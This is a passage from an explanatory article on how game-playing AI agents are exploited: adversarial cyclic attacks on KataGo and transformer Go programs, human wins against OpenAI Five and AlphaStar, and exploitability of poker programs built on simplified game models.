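| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

In total, attack took 18 times as much computing power as defence. A defender only has to learn the answer to a strategy it can already see, while an attacker has to find a new one. Because defending against a known attack takes relatively little computing power, Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might close the gap in the defences, if someone finds a way to produce those attacks with less computation.

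The final adversary beat the networks from every round, even at 4,096 visits. Attackers in rounds 5 to 8 made little headway against deeper search, but they had probably become stuck on poor versions of the attack, and the researchers cut some of those runs short. The last column is therefore weak evidence that the network was becoming harder to beat. The GPU-days in round 4 also include about 420 for a training stage that the researchers later thought they could have skipped.

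The attacks varied, but Tseng and colleagues judge that a person who knew how to beat one would almost certainly know how to beat them all. In the first round, the adversary led the network into forming a loop with an eye. In the second, it built a very large group inside the loop. In rounds 4 to 6, it first claimed territory of its own, then let the network invade and close the loop there. In rounds 7 and 8, the group inside the loop contained kos, which are local fights where the players can take turns recapturing single stones. The last adversary preferred a small diamond of stones.

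The repair carried over a little to variants the agent had not practised. The December 2023 adversary was not used in the nine rounds, so it can serve as a held-out variant. The networks became steadily better at defending against it over the first four rounds, then stopped improving. It won only 5% of its games against v9. The final adversary of the nine rounds beat the December 2023 network, which it had never played before, in 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. Some of what the network learned about one loop applied to others, but not enough to stop an adversary that could search for the exceptions.

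The experiment weakens the claim that KataGo loses only because loops are rare, since loops were no longer rare in v9's recent games. A shortage of data could still be part of the cause. The nine rounds of retraining added only about 2% to the original network's training steps, and only about a tenth of the new data came from games against an adversary. The researchers also set the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, to a tenth of KataGo's normal setting, because the normal one caused a large initial loss of strength. Small adjustments to an already trained network are more likely to patch its counting shortcut than to replace it. A network that met loops often from the start of training might learn a better method, but Tseng and colleagues did not train such a network.

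### Replacing the convolutional network

Wu had suggested that convolutional layers lead the network to overcount the liberties of a loop. Tseng and colleagues tested this by building a Go program around a vision transformer, which divides the board into patches of two by two points and lets each patch draw directly on information from all the others in every layer. They kept KataGo's inputs and output layers, replaced everything between them, and trained the program from random weights using only games it played against itself.

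The finished network had 16 layers and took 563 GPU-days to train. With 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the best humans, and with 65,536 it played slightly above that level. *Vision transformer*, a web page by the same team, describes three games against professionals, two of which the program won.

The original cyclic adversary, which had never played a transformer, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at that setting, and found this attack the easiest of those he copied. The fine-tuning took 409 GPU-days, about three-quarters of the compute used to train the transformer.

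The adversary also beat the transformer on 13-by-13 boards, which is evidence against the objection that 16 layers may be too few to take in a loop spanning the whole board. Loops are smaller on a smaller board, so a network that was merely too shallow should do better there. The researchers also composed a position on an 11-by-11 board where Black was winning. With 512 visits, the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When they swapped one stone to break the loop, the estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the program judged the original position correctly too.

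Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network in the same way as a control. The adversary trained against the transformer also beat this network, so its attack did not depend on anything specific to transformers. In both programs, the weakness appeared early in training and grew as the programs became stronger. The convolutional network developed it at a lower playing strength, which suggests that the transformer may be slightly more robust at a given level of play.

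The experiment shows that a network without convolutions can still have the weakness. It can't show that the network's design is irrelevant, because the transformer learned from games with the same shortage of loops. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper transformer or some other design might solve the problem.

The transformer's one loss to a professional shows an ordinary gap in coverage. Ryan Li beat it by playing the Flying Dagger, a notoriously complicated corner opening. Early versions of KataGo had misplayed the same sequence until its developers added positions from it to the training games. The transformer trained without those positions and developed a similar weakness. Li agreed to avoid the sequence in the next game and lost. The two designs shared a gap that more data could fix, although only ordinary opponents, not a specially trained adversary, had tested the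 fix.

### A hybrid network trained on the same games

The transformer and KataGo each generated their own training games. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu (not KataGo's developer) and colleagues instead trained two ten-block networks on the same million games between strong human players on an online Go server. One network was purely convolutional, and the other, called ResTNet, had transformer blocks in place of three of the ten convolutional blocks.

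The convolutional and hybrid networks each played 30 games against the adversary from each of 24 positions, or 720 in all. The positions came from 24 of the original adversary's games against KataGo, at points where the loop was already in place. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of its games, and the hybrid lost 23.91%. The hybrid was also better at predicting which side would end up owning each point in these positions, with an average squared error of 1.07 against 2.58. On ladders, it predicted the outcome correctly 80% of the time, compared with 59% for the convolutional network.

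With the training games held constant, a different design reduced the error, which is good evidence that design contributes to it and supports the approximation-error view. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the hybrid, and the pure transformer also looked fairly safe until Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned the original adversary against it. The two tests are not directly comparable, because the transformer's games did not start from positions with a loop. The hybrid was also somewhat stronger overall, which may explain part of the difference.

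The convolutional network in this study learned from human games, with no self-play, yet it also misjudged loops badly. The weakness can therefore arise without self-play, probably because large loops are rare in human games as well. However, this network was far weaker than KataGo and may have lost some games through ordinary bad play.

### Three readings of the failures

Tseng and colleagues rule out convolutions as the cause and conclude that self-play is a likely candidate. They suggest that an agent that only meets an opponent with its own strength and habits may stop exploring and settle on a way of judging groups that fails on loops. The transformer's results are consistent with this, but the researchers did not train a comparable program by another method to test it. The network trained on human games is evidence against self-play as a necessary cause, and so are the nine rounds,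 in which the network met opponents that played very differently from it and still did not learn a general defence. However, it met those opponents one at a time, and training against many at once might work better.

Wu thinks there are too many kinds of cyclic fight for the supplied training data to cover. The loop may be large or small, with a big eye, a small eye or none, and the group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. The loop may also be racing against another group outside it, there may be kos, and each group's number of liberties matters. These features combine into an enormous number of situations. Ordinary fights between large groups are just as varied, but self-play explores those reasonably well. On this account, training an adversary uncovers one or two flaws, and once the adversary is winning, training gives it no incentive to find more, so many are left for the next adversary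 to exploit. This explains why each repair works against the old attack and why so many different loops succeed.

But variety alone doesn't explain why an amateur can learn to capture the small group inside the loop in time without studying every combination of eyes, kos and liberties. This suggests a third explanation, that the network fails to generalize between variants that a human finds alike. Tseng and colleagues describe their agents as failing to represent the cyclic shape as a feature, even after training on many examples of it. The partial improvement against the held-out adversary suggests that this failure is not complete.

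The second and third readings agree on most of the facts but differ on what would count as enough data. Wu himself says the network does not generalise enough from ordinary races between large groups to cyclic ones. If the variants share a pattern that the network can learn, each new attack should be harder to find as the collection of past attacks grows, until finding another is no longer practical. If the network learns each variant more or less separately, finding new attacks should stay practical for a very long time. Nine rounds are too few to tell, especially since some adversaries got stuck on poor attacks and others were cut short.

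As with the chess puzzles, the explanation depends on how positions are grouped. If all large loops count as one kind of position, the failure is approximation error, because v9 trained on that kind extensively and still got it wrong. If each variant is its own kind, the failure is a lack of coverage, and developers would have to supply a vast number of kinds, either by hand or by finding them through attacks.

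### The weakness in 2026

The most recent network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024 and has 18 blocks. KataGo began to release stronger 28-block networks that month, but the researchers did not attack them because their modified software could not run them. According to its update log, KataGo's training site added another 28-block network in March 2026 and a larger 40-block network in April 2026. An outside contributor trained the first, mostly on KataGo's public data, with a new method for adjusting the weights. The project began to use the second for self-play after adding it. A recent KataGo release also supports transformer networks.

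Apparently no one has published an attack on either of the 2026 networks by a newly trained adversary, so whether they still have the weakness is an open question. Improvement is reasonable to expect because they are larger and KataGo's developers have had two more years to add positions. But the December 2023 and May 2024 networks had also had more cyclic training than their predecessors, and both lost to a new variant.

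Shin Jin-seo's two wins over KataGo in July 2026 provide little evidence on this question. He won the second game by 4.5 points after 290 moves (천 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*) and the third by 11.5 points after 221 moves (강). Capturing a large loop usually produces a far bigger margin. In the sample games on *Positional adversarial training*, the cyclic adversaries that beat the December 2023 and May 2024 networks won by between 115 and 180 points. Shin's results look like ordinary Go against an opponent that had given him a head start.

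Testing the 2026 networks would mean repeating the 2024 method of fine-tuning an existing cyclic adversary against the new network and raising the network's visits as the adversary improves. Each training game takes more compute with a larger network, but the adversary can stay small. All the adversaries Tseng and colleagues trained had only 6 blocks.

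## Dota 2 and StarCraft II: how players beat agents in public matches

The best-known agents for Dota 2 and StarCraft II ran on their developers' own machines, and the public could play them only for limited periods. The evidence about their weaknesses therefore comes mostly from human opponents, whereas anyone can download KataGo and train an adversary against it for months. The Dota 2 and StarCraft II agents also chose their actions without look-ahead search to correct the network's mistakes before they became moves.

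In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, a building in the enemy base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and buys items with gold earned during the game. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along three lanes towards the enemy base and attack the towers on the way. Each team sees only the area around its own units and buildings.

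### The one-on-one bot of 2017

The AI company OpenAI began with a bot for one-on-one games, which learned mainly by self-play. In August 2017, during The International, the game's main annual tournament, it beat the professional Arteezy 10–0 and the former world champion Dendi 2–0. OpenAI also set the bot up at a live event there, where players tried to beat it by any means in over 1,000 games. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) sorts the successful exploits into three types:

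- Players lured the bot's creeps away. They walked up to the creeps just as these appeared, so that the creeps chased them instead of marching forward. Repeating this produced a train of dozens of creeps running around the map, and the bot's tower slowly wore down.
- Players bought speed. Two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, made them much faster than the bot at the start. That was enough for a quick first kill, and they then needed only one more.
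- Players hit the bot with three to five "razes", a damaging spell, within a short time at the very start of the game. Several highly rated players managed this.

The raze attack takes a lot of skill, so it may work as much because of the player's good aim as because of a specific mistake by the bot. Luring the creeps takes less skill, but it requires a long series of odd moves that helps the player only at the end. Copies of the bot could have tried it against each other, but they were unlikely to find the whole series by chance.

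The professional player Pajkatt won a game against OpenAI's Dota 2 bot by buying a magic wand, which restores health, unusually early. He tempted the bot into a fight that it would normally have won, then healed himself. OpenAI had approved a few dozen item builds (sets of items to buy) for use in training. According to OpenAI, the bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight but had never faced an early wand. OpenAI then added Pajkatt's build to the approved list.

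The early wand created a state that self-play could not have visited, however long training ran, because both copies bought only builds from an approved list. OpenAI reports no later game in which someone tried the early wand again, so the evidence that the fix worked is indirect. Three days later another professional, Sumail, noticed that the bot cast its razes from places where its opponent could not see it, which stops the opponent's wand from gaining the charges it uses to heal. The bot had therefore learned a way to weaken wands, though OpenAI does not credit the new build for it.

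In the same week, self-play exposed and fixed a different weakness without help. A new version of the bot kept losing health at the start of its games, and OpenAI considered going back to the old one. The behaviour turned out to be bait that drew other copies into attacking too eagerly, and with further training the copies learned to counter it. They got practice against the bait because every copy could use it, but they got none against an early wand because no copy could buy one.

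Earlier that year, in March 2017, OpenAI's first agent beat scripted bots but became confused against humans (OpenAI, 2018). The developers then randomised the units' properties during training, such as health, speed and starting level, and the agent began to beat humans. Later, when one test player was consistently beating the agent, they increased the randomisation and the player started to lose. Both changes widened the training distribution, so the results support the coverage view. The evidence is informal, however, because OpenAI did not train a second agent for the same time without the extra variety.

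### How OpenAI Five trained

OpenAI's next agent, OpenAI Five, played five-a-side games with a reduced set of 17 heroes. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) describe a network of about 159 million weights, with one copy for each hero. OpenAI Five trained for ten months, until April 2019, and played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2.

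In 80% of its training games the agent played against its current self. In the other 20% it played against past versions, so that it would not forget how to handle strategies that its latest version no longer used. Each past version i had a score q_i, and the system chose it with a probability p_i proportional to e^(q_i). When the current agent beat that version, its score changed as follows:

q_i ← q_i − 0.01 / (N · p_i)

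Here N is the number of past versions. When the past version won, its score stayed the same. Dividing by p_i compensates for the system picking some versions more often than others. On average, each game against a past version lowers the score of version i by 0.01/N times the agent's win rate against it. The system therefore picks versions that the agent always beats less and less often, and picks versions that still win some games more often. But every opponent in this pool was an earlier version of the same agent and shared many of its habits.

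To add variety, OpenAI randomised the heroes on each team, their starting strength and gold, and the items they bought. It also randomised the health of Roshan, a powerful monster at a fixed place on the map, because self-play had led the agent to stop exploring that part of the game. Early in training the heroes were too weak to kill Roshan, so the agent learned never to go near it and had no reason to try again once they were strong enough. With Roshan's health set at random between zero and its full value, the agent sometimes met an easy version and discovered the reward.

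OpenAI's Dota 2 agents tended to move as a group of five along one lane and fight anyone they met, so OpenAI assigned heroes to random lanes and penalised them for leaving. A later comparison found little benefit from this rule in early training.

### Four days of public games

On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Afterwards the OG player N0tail said that his team would start to win very reliably if it could play 50 games. The AI researcher Irpan (2019) predicted on his blog that once the public could play against the agent, someone would find a trick different enough from its training to beat it.

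OpenAI tested OpenAI Five from 18 to 21 April by letting anyone play it online, in an event called the Arena. Berner and colleagues count 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%, and lost 42, to 29 different teams. In 3,140 of the wins, the humans abandoned the game, sometimes right after choosing heroes. Excluding those games, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

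Press reports give other figures, and some of them cannot be right. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* pairs 4,075 wins with the 99.4% rate, which mixes the two counts. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* gives 42 as the number of winning teams, but that is the number of games the bots lost. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), one team won ten games and three others won three in a row. Those four teams would have won 19 games and the other 25 winning teams at least one each, for a total of at least 44, which is more than the 42 games the bots lost. The reports agree on the ten-game streak.

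OpenAI had switched off learning for the event, so every team faced the same weights and could repeat whatever had worked. Players also shared what they had learned on Reddit and Discord. Even so, GamesBeat reports that the first human win came only after 459 games. The 115 players who beat the agent had an average rating of about 6,500, well above the 5,500 that marked the top 1% of players. Some may simply have played very well. ONE Esports identifies the first winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand.

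The team that won ten games in a row had probably found a method that worked well over half the time, since a team with an even chance in each game would have only about a 0.1% chance of winning ten straight. Exploitability depends on how the agent does against its best opponent, so this team's results are a better guide to it than the agent's 99.4% overall win rate.

According to ONE Esports, the players avoided group fights and attacked buildings along whichever lane the agent had left open, a tactic called split-pushing. They killed the agent's creeps before the creeps could reach the players' base. Buildings there take much less damage when no enemy creeps are near, so the agent's heroes could not break through. The players also used invisibility to escape ambushes, or to attack a building and run away. They bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and the agent was too slow to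 defend its Ancient when it was exposed.

After the Arena, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that nobody had found the easy exploits that affect human-programmed bots. His description is fair, because the winning method required five skilled players to coordinate, while a single strong amateur can beat KataGo by hand.

### Sorting the weaknesses by cause

OpenAI Five used fixed rules instead of its network to choose the order in which heroes bought items and improved their abilities, select which items they kept ready for use, and control the courier that delivers purchases. The builds varied during training, so the agent practised against different items, but it could not change its own purchases during a match to suit an opponent. Brockman called the scripted components "a clear weakness that won't change with training". Weaknesses caused by these rules come from neither unvisited game states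 nor approximation error.

Brockman listed invisibility among the things the agent could still learn, but its scripted item purchases may have been part of the problem. Players mostly reveal invisible heroes with items they buy, and OpenAI Five could not decide to buy more of them.

The agent must also have faced invisible heroes often. The 17 heroes included Riki, whose main ability is to become invisible. Each game used ten of the 17, chosen at random, so Riki would have appeared in about 59% of training games once he had joined the pool. However, Berner and colleagues remark that humans and OpenAI Five played Riki very differently. The agent could therefore have had thousands of years of practice against invisible heroes but almost none against the way humans use them. Training that would seem to cover invisible heroes well if we counted games with Riki might not cover them at all if we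 counted only games with human-style raids.

Split-pushing fits the coverage view better. Early in training, OpenAI Five looked for large group fights and fell far behind if its opponents avoided them. The final version gathered resources when it was behind but still relied heavily on group battles. In self-play, such an agent probably rarely met an opponent that refused to fight for a whole game.

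The slow defence of the Ancient is harder to explain by missing experience, since every game played to its end finishes with the loss of one, giving the agent many chances to learn. However, those Ancients may have fallen mostly to a full team after a lost battle and seldom to a quick raid by one or two heroes, in which case the agent had little experience of such raids.

Other faults arose in parts of the game that training covered well. OpenAI Five undervalued the hero Earthshaker because it had trouble with the geometry of one of his spells, which raises a wall across the ground. Earthshaker was in the same random rotation as the other heroes, so a shortage of games with him probably does not explain the fault.

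The agent also performed rare actions poorly because they shared parts of the network with common ones. In 2018 it often dropped wards, items that reveal an area of the map, in the direction it was walking, because a single output chose both where to move and where to place a ward. OpenAI suspected that the output was using most of its capacity for movement, and split it in two. It also gave teleporting across the map its own output, because ordinary fighting would otherwise have drowned out the signal from that rare action. These were approximation errors, and the developers addressed them by changing the network, although rarity helped cause them.

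OpenAI could not always tell the causes apart. When it tried to train with 25 heroes, the new heroes improved too slowly to reach professional level in time. OpenAI (2019) hypothesized that the network was too small, the opponents were poorly selected, or the training was too short, but it did not have time to test these explanations before the match against OG.

### A loss that the agent predicted

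OpenAI Five lost a public game in a different way in August 2018. It had won the first two games of a match against five very strong players, four of whom had played professionally. For the third game, OpenAI let the audience choose the agent's heroes, and the audience deliberately chose a bad combination. According to OpenAI (2018), the agent's estimate of its chance of winning was 2.9% before the game began. The estimate reached 17% at one point, and the agent lost after about 36 minutes.

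The network had judged the situation correctly, whereas KataGo's network predicts a win for most of a cyclic attack. The audience exploited a bad starting position, which neither more training games nor a more accurate network would have made good. (One game cannot show that 2.9% was the right figure, but it agrees with the result.)

The same output could help explain the Arena losses. If OpenAI Five's estimate stayed high until its Ancient was under attack, the network misjudged split-pushing the way KataGo misjudges loops. If the estimate fell early, the network detected the danger but had not learned how to respond. OpenAI has not published the estimates for those games.

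The agent lost two more games later that month at The International, to a Brazilian professional team and a group of Chinese stars. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that the agent had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. Its opponents won through better high-level strategy over long games. OpenAI responded mainly with more training of the same kind, and the version that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the August version. More self-play made the agent generally stronger, but players could still exploit it in the Arena.

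### MaNa and the StarCraft II ladder

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy all the opponent's buildings. Players choose one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, each with its own units. As in Dota 2, a player sees only the areas near their own units.

DeepMind built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II. The agent first learned to imitate human games and then improved by playing in a league of agents, so it did not rely on self-play alone. In December 2018 it beat the professionals TLO and MaNa 5–0 each. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that in those matches the agent could read the details of every visible unit at once, whereas a human must move a camera around the map.

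On 24 January 2019 MaNa won a live game against an AlphaStar prototype that had to move a camera, as he did, and had trained for only seven days. He repeatedly flew a warp prism, an aircraft that carries ground troops, to the edge of AlphaStar's base. A reader commenting on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* recalled that the agent chased the aircraft with three oracles, which cannot shoot at flying units. One phoenix, which can shoot at them, would have ended the threat.

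An oracle has the same limits in every game, so the agent's failure to learn them looks like approximation error. But the prototype had little training, and the camera restricted what it could observe. DeepMind estimated from its internal ratings that the camera version was almost as strong as the version without a camera, so the restriction alone may not explain the loss. One game cannot settle the cause, and MaNa did not get a rematch to test whether the trick would work again.

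A later version of AlphaStar played on StarCraft II's public European servers in the summer of 2019. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, it placed in the top 0.15% of the region's 90,000 players and won 61 of 90 games against high-ranked opponents. DeepMind hid AlphaStar's identity and changed accounts after some players became suspicious. Unlike the Arena teams, most of these opponents did not know what they were playing, and they could not study it over many games. The 29 losses therefore came against ordinary strong play, and they probably understate how easily a prepared opponent could exploit AlphaStar.

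### Ninety replays

DeepMind released the recordings of those 90 games. Liu (2021) examined them in *Rethinking of AlphaStar* and found that the agent controlled its units with great precision but rarely adapted its plans. It played nearly the same opening with each race. In 93.3% of its games as Zerg, it built a second base and then attacked with the same type of unit. It also scouted little. As Terran, it mostly did not scout, and as Zerg, it scouted with slow flying units instead of faster workers, so it sometimes lost to early attacks it had not seen coming.

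Several of the games contain mistakes that a human beginner would soon stop making:

- AlphaStar attacked a position defended by lurkers, which are invisible while they attack. It retreated and returned for minutes without building a unit that could detect them, although it had everything it needed to build one.
- As Terran, it tried for about five minutes to put buildings on ground that its opponent had covered with creep, a substance on which Terran cannot build. The game rejected the order each time.
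- In a game where both armies attacked the opposing base at once, AlphaStar had 135 units of population against its opponent's 38. The human destroyed its buildings first and won, while AlphaStar's soldiers wandered around the map.

Liu attributes these failures to a lack of reasoning and planning. A human who knows that invisible units need a detector can work out how to respond to lurkers, while AlphaStar must have learned the response from human games or from training. This can be read as a coverage argument, in which the losses come from what training left out. It also implies that a network that generalised better would need less coverage.

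The game most like the Go results involved a cannon rush, an attack in which a player secretly builds defensive cannons beside the enemy base. AlphaStar had learned to defend against this by sending its workers to destroy the buildings before they were finished. One opponent placed two supporting buildings in a narrow space with a cannon between them. The workers became separated, the cannon survived, and AlphaStar lost. Like KataGo after its cyclic training, AlphaStar could handle the familiar version of an attack but not a variant. Liu thinks more training might reduce the problem.

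Such practice could fade during training. DeepMind reported that in its earlier league, cannon rushes were popular at first and the agents abandoned them as they improved. The agents would then have practised their defence against these rushes less and could have forgotten it, much as the Go agent of Timbers and colleagues seems to have forgotten end-of-game boards. This is conjecture for the version that played on the public servers, because it trained in a later league. DeepMind (2019) added agents to that league whose only purpose was to expose the main agent's weaknesses, partly to keep abandoned strategies in use.

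Liu's evidence is limited because he chose the cases himself, mostly from lost games, and did not check how often human players of the same rank make similar mistakes. AlphaStar's narrow choice of openings also made it predictable, a weakness that fits neither the unvisited-states explanation nor the approximation-error one.

### What nobody counted

Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind published how often the situations in which their agents lost had occurred in training. The only known case is Pajkatt's early wand, which never occurred in training because OpenAI's approved list excluded it. It is the best evidence from either game that exploits come from unvisited states. Explanations of the other losses rest on guesses about what copies of an agent would do to each other.

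OpenAI could have counted the self-play games that featured split-pushing, using a definition set in advance, such as one team taking several towers while avoiding every group fight. It could have gone further with a repair test, adding such opponents to training and then inviting different teams to try variants of the method. But OpenAI had announced three days before the Arena opened that it was retiring OpenAI Five as a competitor, and DeepMind later declared its StarCraft II challenge complete.

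OpenAI later trained a second agent, Rerun, from random weights between May and June 2019, using the final design and the final version of the game. Rerun used about 20% as much computing power as OpenAI Five and won over 98% of its games against it. The network design could therefore support much stronger play than the Arena agent achieved, so a general capacity limit is unlikely to explain the Arena losses. However, a stronger agent can share its predecessor's specific weaknesses, as KataGo's successive networks did. Rerun never played the public, so nobody knows whether split-pushing would have beaten it too.

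## Poker: errors that remain when training covers the whole modelled game

Poker researchers can check which weaknesses remain when training covers the whole modelled game, something nobody checked for Dota 2 or StarCraft II. They choose exactly which situations a program trains on, and in some versions of poker they can compute how much it would lose to its best response.

Most of this work studies heads-up (two-player) Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards and bets over four rounds, while up to five shared cards appear face up. On each turn a player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise. Limit hold'em has fixed bet sizes, while no-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount up to all their chips. Before each hand, one player puts in a forced bet called the big blind and the other puts in half as much. Researchers measure results in thousandths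 of a big blind (mBB) per hand. A player who always folds loses an average of 750 mBB per hand, because they give up a whole big blind in half the hands and half of one in the rest.

### Learning at every decision point

The standard method is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a form of self-play. The program stores a separate strategy for every decision point, which consists of everything the player to move can see: their own cards, the shared cards and the bets so far. For each action there, it keeps a running total of regret, meaning how much more it would have won by always taking that action than by playing as it did. In the next round of training, it chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets:

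probability of action a = R⁺(a) / Σ R⁺(b)

Here R⁺ is the total regret, or zero if that total is negative, and the sum runs over all actions. If the totals are −20 for folding, 30 for calling and 10 for raising, the program never folds, calls 75% of the time and raises 25% of the time.

The method weights each regret by the chance that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to that decision point. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that this weighting lets the program reduce regret for the whole game by reducing it separately at each decision point. The average of its strategies over all rounds then approaches a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit.

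In its basic form, CFR goes through every decision point in every iteration and computes the value of every action, including actions that neither copy of the program currently uses. If the program responds badly to a raise that its copy never makes, the copy's regret for not raising grows until it starts to raise, and the program then learns a better response. In ordinary self-play, the copy would first have to try the raise by chance.

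### Grouping hands and leaving out bets

No-limit hold'em has about 10^160 decision points, far too many to store. Developers therefore built a smaller model of the game, called an abstraction, solved it with CFR and used the solution in the real game. They simplified the game in two ways.

The program's designers grouped hands of similar strength and gave each group a single strategy. This creates a capacity limit, because the program can't play two hands in the same group differently, however long it trains.

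Second, they allowed only a few bet sizes, often a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet. Opponents can bet other amounts, which lead to situations that are absent from training by design. The program has to translate such a bet into one in its model. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) describes the rule that one program used in a 2007 competition. If a bet b falls between modelled sizes a and c, the program compares b/a with c/b and picks the size with the smaller ratio.

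Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the model contains bets of 100 and 900. The rule treats bets below 300 as 100 and bets above 300 as 900. An opponent who bets 290 gets the response meant for a bet of 100, because 290 is closer to 100 than to 900 as a ratio (290/100 is 2.9, and 900/290 is 3.1). With a hand that wins 35% of the time, calling a bet of 100 earns 0.35 × 200 − 0.65 × 100 = 5 chips on average, so the program calls. Against the real bet of 290, the call loses 52 chips on average (0.35 × 390 − 0.65 × 290 = −52).

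The program responds to a bet of 310 chips as if it were 900. Suppose the pot is 100 chips and the program folds to a 900-chip bet 90% of the time, so that a bluff of that size breaks even with a hand that can't win if called. A 310-chip bluff with the same hand then earns an average of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 310 = 59 chips. The opponent can therefore bet 290 with strong hands and 310 with weak ones, and profit from both.

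### When a more detailed model does worse

Waugh and colleagues tested developers' long-held assumption that a more detailed model would produce a safer strategy. They used Leduc hold'em, a six-card game (two kings, two queens and two jacks) in which they could compute exploitability exactly. Each player gets one private card, and one shared card appears between two betting rounds. The researchers limited which game situations the program, its training opponent or both could tell apart. Exploitability here is in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

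| What the program could tell apart | What its training opponent could tell apart | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Every card | Every card | 0 |
| Own card exactly | Every card | 55.2 |
| Own card: king or not | Every card | 69.0 |
| Own card: king or not | Own card: king or not | 272.2 |
| Own card exactly | Own card exactly | 359.9 |
| Every card | Own card exactly | 491.0 |

Players with a limited view knew only whether the shared card matched their own. When both sides could tell queens from jacks, exploitability rose from 272.2 to 359.9. Adding bet sizes could also raise exploitability. In a no-limit version, exploitability was 238.0 when the model had only all-in bets and 373.3 when it also had pot-sized bets.

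The table separates the effect of a program's own limits from the effect of its training opponent's limits. A program that knew its own card exactly, but knew only whether the shared card matched it, had an exploitability of 55.2 after training against an unrestricted opponent and 359.9 after training against an opponent with the same limits. A program with no limits of its own had the highest exploitability, 491.0, after training against a limited opponent.

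Waugh and colleagues explain the effect with a tiny game. The program picks a row, the opponent picks a column, and the table shows what the program wins.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the opponent has only option c in the model. A program that has only option B wins at least 5 against any real opponent. If the program also has option A in the model, it switches to A, which wins 8 against c. A real opponent then answers with d, and the program wins nothing. The extra option does harm because the model leaves out d. Waugh and colleagues proved that a more detailed view for the program never hurts if its training opponent plays the full game, but in large games that training takes too much computation.

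In the card experiments, training included every deal and every bet but not every way of playing, because an opponent that can't tell a queen from a jack can't bet more often with queens. In poker, the value of a situation depends on which hands the opponent would hold there. A program can therefore see the same cards and bets many times and still learn the wrong value for them, because its training opponent reaches that situation with the wrong mix of hands. Go doesn't have this problem, because both players see the whole board.

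### Measuring limit hold'em exactly

Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, made the first exact measurements of exploitability in full limit hold'em. The game has 9.17 × 10^17 states, and visiting each one would take about ten years at three billion states a second. Their method steps through only the bets and cards that both players can see, and at each point it evaluates all of a player's possible hands together. It also treats deals as the same if they differ only by a swap of suits. The calculation takes about 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

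Best responses to seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition won between 135 and 422 mBB per hand, while a strong professional aims to win at least 50 against ordinary opponents. Match results did not reflect the differences in exploitability between the programs. Hyperborean lost to the top-ranked program, Rockhopper, by only 3 mBB per hand, but its exploitability was 135 and Rockhopper's was 300.

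More detailed models did help in this game. With each of four ways of grouping hands, exploitability fell as the number of groups grew, so the reversals in Leduc hold'em don't seem to be common at this scale. But longer training on the same model eventually made programs worse. When Johanson and colleagues ran billions of rounds of CFR on two models of equal size, exploitability kept falling in the model, but in the full game it fell quickly at first and then rose slowly. They call this overfitting.

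Training with deliberately wrong payoffs could help. In one model, increasing the winner's payoff by 7% during training lowered exploitability in the real game from 267.2 to 261.4. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the change masked some of the errors from grouping.

In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues removed the grouping and ran a faster form of CFR on the whole of limit hold'em. The game has 1.38 × 10^13 decision points when those that differ only by suit count as one. That is about 360 times as many as the largest model solved before, which had 3.8 × 10^10 according to lecture slides from Swarthmore College. Their program, Cepheus, took over 900 years of processor time, and its strategy fills 11 terabytes. According to the slides, its exploitability is below 1 mBB per game. Even an opponent who played the best response for a lifetime would have about a 5% chance of finishing behind.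 Almost all the exploitability of earlier programs had therefore come from their simplified models, and more training on those models could not have removed it.

### Losing more than a player who always folds

No-limit hold'em is too large for an exact calculation. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response (LBR), which gives a lower bound on exploitability. LBR plays against a program whose strategy it can look up. It starts with all the hands the program could hold and updates their probabilities after each of the program's actions. It then picks the action that would win most if nobody bet again for the rest of the hand. When there is no bet to match, a bet of a chips is worth

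f · P + (1 − f) · [w · (P + a) − (1 − w) · a]

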